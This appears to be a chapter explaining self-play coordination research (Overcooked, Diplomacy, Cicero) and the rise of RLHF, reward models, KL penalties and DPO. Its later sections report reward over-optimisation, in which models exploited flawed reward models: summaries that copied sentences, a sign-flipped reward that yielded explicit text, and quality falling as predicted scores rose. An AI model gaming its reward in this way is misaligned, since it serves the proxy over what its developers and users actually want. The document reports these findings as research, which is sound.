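The same article puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99 per cent. If that had been his real chance in all three games, he would have had only a 3 per cent chance of losing at least one. Estimates like this usually come from Go programs, whose value networks learn from games between copies of the same program. If this one came from KataGo, it is the chance that KataGo would win from Shin's position against a copy of itself. It does not account for human mistakes, and KataGo's record against professionals given two stones suggests that those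 mistakes are often worth more than 17 points.

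## Overcooked and Diplomacy: games with people who do not play like the program

A Go program loses little by overestimating a human opponent, because the human's mistakes help the program. When the human is a partner, the same mistakes hurt both of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game tree in which both players receive the same reward. The program aims for the highest reward, 8, but the human makes the wrong choice and both get 1, the lowest in the tree.

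### Why self-play is safer in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. A game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, so a program does not need to know which one its opponent has learned. KataGo's losses show that real programs can fall far short of an equilibrium, but an equilibrium is still the right goal for self-play in these games.

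In games with shared goals, a program can do well with its own copy and badly with another partner. For example, two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor. If both walk clockwise, or both anticlockwise, they each get a reward of 1. If they walk in opposite directions, they collide and get 0. Both ways of avoiding collisions are equilibria, and self-play may settle on either. A program that learned to go clockwise gets 1 with its own copy but 0 with a partner who always goes anticlockwise. Its training score doesn't show this failure because it comes only from games with the copy.

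More training does not help either. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain that in a zero-sum game each side keeps trying to exploit the other, which exposes both to new kinds of play. But once two cooperating copies both go clockwise, neither gains by reversing alone, so they stop exploring.

With more than two players, the guarantee can fail even in a zero-sum game, because a player may do badly if several others follow a different equilibrium.

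### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns both players a reward of 20. The state includes where the cooks are, which way they face, and where the food and plates are. On each step, each cook chooses one of six actions: move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

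The researchers used five kitchens and trained separate agents for each. Some agents learned by self-play, and others learned in a small population whose members practised with one another. A third kind learned with a model of a human player as its partner. To build this model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. Because the model's policy was fixed, the learner faced an ordinary Markov decision process. In most kitchens the learner first practised with itself and then gradually switched to the human model, since learners that started with a competent human model tended to let it do all the cooking.

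In simulation, the agents trained by self-play or in a population did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with a second human model, which the researchers had trained on different recordings. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent, for 400 steps per game. The agents trained with the human model outscored both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. In some kitchens, they and their human partners outscored pairs of people.

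The overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers had excluded 41 games, mostly because people were watching the agent or getting in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The exclusion is awkward in a study of partners who behave unexpectedly, although a cooking agent can't be expected to do well with someone who won't cook.

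In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually went in only one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the partners gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation.

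A bad model of the partner can also be worse than none. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that predicted what its partner would do and searched for the best actions in response. It did well when the prediction was exact, but when they gave it one human model and paired it with the other, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

They also gave another possible explanation for their main result. The human model behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so it may have helped only by exposing the learner to more varied states. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one self-play agent on many different kitchens.

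### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Attacks usually need support, so players form alliances even though only one of them can win outright.

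If nobody wins, the score of a player with $C_i$ centres is $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. The seven scores always add up to 100 per cent, so seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained at Facebook to play the version of Diplomacy without messages. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so one network proposes a few promising ones and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. On each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed combinations and draws its orders from it. It learned by self-play, without any human games.

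DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. The humans could practise against it beforehand. DORA scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. Like KataGo, it was still exploitable, and a program trained to beat it won about 90 per cent of the time.

In seven-player Diplomacy, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and adds a short search.

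| The one player | The six others | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than average against six copies of SearchBot, but SearchBot also did worse than average against six copies of DORA, so weakness alone does not explain DORA's result. Even agents from two different training runs of DORA could not play successfully together. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the runs had probably reached different equilibria. In a joint attack, for example, one ally must move and the other must support exactly that move. Either ally can take either role, but the attack fails if both choose the same one.

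### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to start from human play and penalise a program for moving away from it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first train a network to imitate people. Let $\text{human}(a)$ be the probability it gives to action $a$, and let $u(a)$ be the action's expected utility. The program then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

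$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\text{human}(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, the basis of the KL penalties in Ataraxos, here with the imitation of people as the reference policy. The number $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The best policy chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \text{human}(a)\,\exp\!\big(u(a)/\lambda\big).$$

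Suppose people choose action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, and the utilities are 0 for A and 1 for B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and B gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.639, gives probabilities of about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

This mixture has an expected utility of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.20, which leaves 0.25. Copying people exactly has an expected utility of 0.1 and no penalty, so its total is 0.1. Always choosing B has a utility of 1 and a penalty of 1.15, so its total is −0.15.

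| $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the program takes the action with the highest utility, regardless of how people usually play. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it only imitates human play.

If two actions have the same utility, the exponential factors cancel, and the program chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, whatever $\lambda$ is. For example, if both directions round a kitchen are equally good but 90 per cent of people follow a convention of walking clockwise, the program also walks clockwise 90 per cent of the time. The program never chooses an action to which the imitation policy gives a probability of zero, however good that action may be.

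In a real game, the utility of an action depends on what the other players do. The method therefore applies the formula to every player, recalculates the utilities from the predicted moves, and repeats this many times, averaging the predictions.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built this method into self-play. Its program, Diplodocus, models the other players with $\lambda$ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on most turns, while it uses 0.0001 itself. If an action raises the expected score by 0.001, a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 by 1.01. Diplodocus therefore plays close to the best response but models some of the others as following human habits closely.

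The researchers tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different $\lambda$ values.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score in 50 games | Rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
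| Diplodocus-Low | Same, with a weaker pull for some players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks include only players with at least five games and adjust for the strength of the opposition. BRBot resembles the agents trained with a human model in Overcooked, and its score was within the margin of error of both versions of Diplodocus. The tournament is therefore better evidence for using human games than for this way of using them. In separate tests, starting self-play from human play was not enough, because without a penalty the program drifted away from human moves as training went on.

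### Cicero

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. Nothing in self-play from scratch would lead a program to negotiate in English. Cicero, a program built at Meta, combined a language model with the same kind of planner as Diplodocus. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

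The planner starts from a model that imitates human play and takes the conversation into account, so a message can change $\text{human}(a)$ for the player who sent it. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes that France and England stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85 per cent probability that the English fleet will withdraw, and it withdraws its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90 per cent probability and attacks first. If England agrees but asks France to leave two provinces undefended, Cicero keeps its armies there because the planner estimates that accepting the request would weaken France too much.

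Cicero then chooses a plan, made up of its own orders and the orders it will try to get the other player to give, and the language model writes a message to fit that plan. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93 per cent of these messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent when the language model was given the game but not the plan. Filters removed many of the remaining bad messages, including some that would have revealed too much to an enemy.

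Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its 82 opponents did not know they were playing a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

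Cicero scored 1.8 times the average player's 14.3 per cent, which is a strong result. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that it scored more than twice as much as its opponents, but scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so a high score for Cicero automatically lowers theirs. The short negotiation periods probably helped to hide its mistakes, since people in a hurry also contradict themselves. Cicero could negotiate about the current turn, but it did not consider how a message might affect another player's trust later in the game.

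### Cooperating without human games

Later work on Overcooked has weakened the conclusion, suggested by the success of these programs, that cooperation with people requires data from people. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and paired them with one another. They then trained ten more, still only by self-play, but started their practice games from situations that arise when different agents meet.

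| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself / with others | Varied starts: with itself / with others |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

The varied starts greatly improved scores with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the original problem to unfamiliar states rather than incompatible conventions. That explanation fits Forced Coordination well, but in Coordination Ring, where agents have to agree on a direction, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained.

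Jha and colleagues carried out the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens, drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible ones, and tested them with 80 people in two kitchens the agents had never seen. The agents scored higher than self-play agents trained in those two kitchens. They scored lower than agents trained with E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict its actions, but people found them more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often.

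In the newest study with people, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several self-play agents across many kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage. A new agent then practised with all of these partners across many kitchens and learned to predict the next state, which requires anticipating what the partner will do. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. The new agent earned the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. With a skilled partner it tended to put an onion in the nearest pot, while with a beginner it tended to finish a soup that was nearly full.

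Carroll and colleagues found that an agent that practises only with itself in one kitchen is a poor partner, and that finding has therefore held up. Varied kitchens help, but Zhang and colleagues found that self-play agents trained across them still form conventions. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at the same goal, such agents scored only about half as much as the new method with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar places. The idea that good cooperation requires training on human games has held up less well, since the best agent in the 2026 study was trained without them. But the people in that study did not play with E3T or with an agent trained on a human model, so it remains unclear whether human games would have helped further.

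In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked large language models to write a policy as computer code, test it against itself and revise it. They told the models that the policy would have to work with independently developed partners. In one of the harder kitchens of OvercookedV2, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 when paired with themselves and 36 when paired with one another. Policies written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 and 191, and those by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. No people took part in these tests, but the language models had learned from human writing, which may be one reason they made compatible choices.

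In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the researchers gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use. They then trained a program by self-play while pulling it towards the resulting policy, much as Diplodocus stays close to a policy that imitates people. Of the methods they compared, this one did best when paired with bots trained on human games.

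## From game scores to human preferences: how the framework reached language models

Overcooked and Diplomacy are difficult for a program partly because the other players are people with their own habits. In games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, a learner can usually play alone. Even in Pong, the game's program controls the opposing paddle and does not learn, so the learner can treat the paddle as part of the environment. The one-player Markov decision process therefore fits without assuming a rational opponent.

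### Atari: the score as the reward

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained a neural network to play seven Atari games from screen images. A single image does not show which way a ball is moving, so they defined the state as the whole sequence of screens and moves so far, but in practice the network received four recent screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It chose among the 4 to 18 joystick moves each game allowed, and the reward was the change in the score.

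To save computation, the agent looked at the screen and chose a move only on every fourth frame. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible to the agent, because they blink at a matching rate, so the state left out something that could destroy the player's ship. The researchers switched to every third frame for that game.

The method, *deep Q-learning*, replaces the table in Christopher Watkins's Q-learning with a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each action. Training moves the estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Suppose the agent fires a torpedo. The score has not changed yet, but the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is about 0.79, so training raises an estimate of 0.5 for firing. Training on successive screens is inefficient and sometimes unstable because they are nearly identical. Mnih and colleagues therefore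 stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them.

| Game | Random play | Trained network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Qbert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The expert had practised each game for about two hours, and the network beat the expert's score on three of the seven games. Mnih and colleagues called its play on Beam Rider close to human, although it averaged only 55 per cent of the expert's score. It was far behind on the other three, which require planning further ahead. Still, one method had learned all seven games with almost unchanged settings. Earlier attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers had gone less well, and many researchers had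 concluded that the approach worked only in backgammon.

The researchers set the training reward at +1 for any gain in points and −1 for any loss, because point values vary widely from game to game. A plan that earns 10 points three times therefore gets a reward of 3, while one that earns 200 points once gets a reward of 1. The DeepMind group published a fuller account of the method in *Nature* in 2015. Some games remained difficult, but by 2020 a program with a separate controller for its learning had succeeded on 57 games, according to the book *Learning to Play* (2026).

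### Learning the reward from comparisons

An Atari game calculates its own score, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. A person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define or demonstrate it. But training can require thousands of hours of experience, so having that person score everything a learner does would take far too long.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the score with a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict what people prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

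1. The agent acts, and a policy gradient method trains it to get more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the clip in which "better things happen". The person may also call a tie or answer "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's predicted probability that the person picks the first is

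$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 between two clips predicts an even split. A gap of 1.0 predicts that the person picks the clip with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2.0 predicts 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The clips are in effect the players, and the person's choice is the result of the game. A reward gap of 1.0 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

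The formula assumes that a person usually picks the better clip and makes more mistakes when the clips are close in quality. People also sometimes make mistakes on easy comparisons, so the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance of a random answer. This lowers the prediction for a gap of 1.0 to 71 per cent and limits it to 95 per cent, however large the gap.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every clip leaves all predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore had to set the average and spread of the rewards. Unlike a reward of +1 in chess, which means a win, a learned reward of +1 has meaning only in comparison with other learned rewards.

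The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task, and on the same seven Atari games, using 5,500 per game. They blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not read it. On the robot tasks, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The Atari results were mixed. The researchers also trained agents on artificial comparisons, in which a computer always picked the clip with the higher true score. These agents roughly matched agents trained directly on the score in Beam Rider and Pong, but never did in Breakout and Space Invaders. Real people's comparisons usually worked about as well as the artificial ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent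 trained by people did better than one trained on the score. Random driving rarely overtakes anyone, so a beginner can learn little from the score, whereas people also rewarded getting closer to the next car. Each result with real people comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The method was most useful where no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 human comparisons, made in under an hour.

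The method failed when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on clumsy early play and had captured only part of what the game rewards. Collecting new comparisons during training corrected this, because people then judged the agent's current behaviour.

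### From clips to text

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It can then write fluently, but it reproduces bad writing as readily as good.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the comparison method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Paid labelers read the start of a passage and picked the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88 per cent of comparisons when the aim was cheerful text, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description. They also preferred its cheerful text in 77 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on scores from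 an automatic classifier of product reviews.

The method worked less well for summaries, even with 60,000 choices. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these copied summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the models had learned what the labelers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted.

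A programming error in the same project reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still produced fluent text but was now trained to get the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

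Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored their labelers more closely and collected comparisons in large batches. Their data set contains 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, correcting for length lowered the preference by about five points, to 65 per cent.

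OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, which they made from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies. Ranking nine replies yields 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from them.
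3. The model wrote replies to 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning raised their predicted reward.

Labelers preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3's replies 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some example replies. They even preferred replies from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where a reply should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT's replies contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3's. The prompts came mostly from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

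This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, relied on it too.

### A reply as a game

The terms from the noughts-and-crosses board carry over to text:

| | Noughts and crosses | Atari | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The marks and whose turn it is | Recent screens | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | Marking a square | A joystick move | The next token, or the whole reply |
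| Transition | The mark appears and the opponent replies | The game produces the next screens | The token joins the text |
| Reward | The result, at the end | Changes in the score | The reward model's score, at the end |
| Other player | An opponent | Part of the game's program | None |

The transition is the simplest of the three. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is certain, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The large number of actions makes the problem difficult. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length used in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. For comparison, Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess.

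A language model writes its reply without an opponent moving between tokens. During InstructGPT's training, each episode ends with the reply, so the user never answers it. People judge replies instead of playing against the model, and they do most of this judging before reinforcement learning begins. Some later methods bring back a second player by treating preferences as a two-player game.

The text so far may not be the whole state, because two people can type the same question and need different answers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats the text as an observation, like a hand of cards in a game where other cards are hidden.

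If the action is the whole reply, each game lasts a single step. Researchers call such a problem a *bandit*, after the slot machine, where each pull of the lever brings a payout and has no effect on the next pull. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's environment this way. Stiennon and colleagues instead count each token as a step. They use a discount factor of 1, and the reward model gives no reward until the summary is finished.

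The two readings set the same goal, because the return is the final reward in both. In the simplest policy gradient they also produce the same update. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$(R-b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline that depends only on the prompt, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. Every token gets the same credit, whether it helped or not.

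Treating each token as an action matters when a value network estimates the final reward during the reply. Suppose the estimate is 1.2 after the prompt and 1.8 after a strong first sentence, and the finished reply scores 1.5. The first token has an advantage of +0.3 and the first token of the second sentence has an advantage of −0.3, so training reinforces the opening and discourages the continuation. InstructGPT used such a value network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

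### The price of moving away

The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores for anything else may be meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues tried training without any restraint, using an automatic measure of cheerfulness as the reward. The model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they used a KL penalty, as the Diplomacy researchers later did to keep Diplodocus near human play. With $\rho$ for the language model before reinforcement learning, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty, the full reward is

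$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the reply has become. Averaged over the replies that $\pi$ writes, it is the KL divergence.

Take $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. Reply A scores 2.0 with the reward model and has a log-ratio of 12, which means that training has made it about 160,000 times as likely as before. Reply B scores 1.5 with a log-ratio of 2, so it is about 7 times as likely. Then

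$$R_A = 2.0 - 0.1 \times 12 = 0.8, \qquad R_B = 1.5 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.3.$$

The reward model predicts that 62 per cent of people would prefer A, but training favours B. With $\lambda = 0.03$, the weight used for Reddit posts, A nets 1.64 and B 1.44, so training favours A. The two tie at $\lambda = 0.05$. The theory doesn't determine the right weight, so researchers choose it by experiment.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from always writing the same kind of reply and to keep its replies similar to those the reward model was trained on. As in Diplomacy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by $\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

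*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges this formula. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal $\lambda \ln(\pi/\rho)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. If their log-ratios are 12 and 2 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the reward gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which gives a predicted preference of 73 per cent for the first. A developer can adjust the language model until these predictions fit people's choices, without training a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. *SP3O* (2026) also needs no reward model, but it keeps the policy gradient and learns from comparisons of short segments of behaviour, much as in the 2017 experiments.

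### Do preferences fit on one scale?

RLHF scores each reply with a single number and trains the model to raise that score. Lambert and colleagues object that this borrows an assumption from control problems and games, where success is clearly defined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies such a number only for a person whose preferences meet its conditions, but RLHF uses one to represent the pooled choices of many people, whose preferences may not meet those conditions.

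One condition is that preferences are not circular. If someone prefers reply A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three choices. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three replies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and this cycle is a simple example of the difficulty.

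Pooling also hides disagreement among labelers. Suppose 60 per cent of them always want a short answer and 40 per cent always want a long one. The reward model fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of short answers. It would learn the same gap if every labeler were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer six times in ten. In both cases, a policy that maximises the reward without a KL penalty writes only short answers. This would hardly matter to the nearly indifferent labelers, but 40 per cent of the divided group would always get answers of the length they don't want.

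Lambert and colleagues add that preferences change over time and depend on how the choices appear on the screen. In the studies they cite, reward models agreed with people in only about 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. This average does not show whether the disagreements come from carelessness or from real differences in values.

Defenders of the single scale reply that the preference formula already allows for inconsistent choices, since it predicts probabilities. They can also draw on the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that one can compare the strength of different people's preferences, which would allow a designer to add them up despite Arrow's theorem. But a labeler who only picks the better response gives no direct information about how strong that preference is.

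Ouyang and colleagues claim only that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not "human values" in general. They also tested whether those preferences were specific to the labelers who had supplied the data. A reward model predicted the choices of labelers from its training group with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6 per cent. New labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. These results are good evidence against overfitting to individuals, but weaker evidence about the wider public, because the new labelers came from the same hiring firms.

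Another approach is to keep several scales. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) gives a robot separate rewards for different aims and estimates from a user's comparisons how much weight that user puts on each. This would deal with the short and long answers, since each user could get the kind they prefer. It still assumes that one person's preferences add up to a single number, so it would not help someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

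In practice the single scale has been useful as a rough estimate that improves the average choice, much as Shannon's chess formula was. A rough estimate becomes a problem when a program searches hard for the option with the highest estimate.

### Over-optimisation

KataGo lost to its adversary because the adversary could train against a frozen version of the program until it found positions that KataGo misjudged. A reward model also stays fixed during RLHF, while the language model tries millions of replies and learns to produce more like those that score highest, including any that the reward model overrates.

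Stiennon and colleagues saw this in their summaries. They trained several policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first, but with more optimisation they got worse while their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Measuring the whole curve with human judges would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from them. The researchers then trained language models against a small reward model and scored the replies with the gold one. With $d$ for the square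 root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the set-up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
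| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

At a divergence of 149, the benefit of training is gone, and beyond that the replies are worse than before training. A larger reward model has a smaller $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the peak moves to a divergence of 106 and rises to 3.09.

Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. A high score is always partly luck, so choosing replies by score also selects for lucky errors. This slows the gains but does not reverse them if the errors are well-behaved. The fall comes mainly from replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

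In these experiments, the KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, as ending the training sooner would have done, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Fresh comparisons should help more. If one collects them and trains a new reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points along the way, the researchers' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time. This fits the experience with Pong, where comparisons from the start of training were not enough.

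Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of people's. Correcting for response length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

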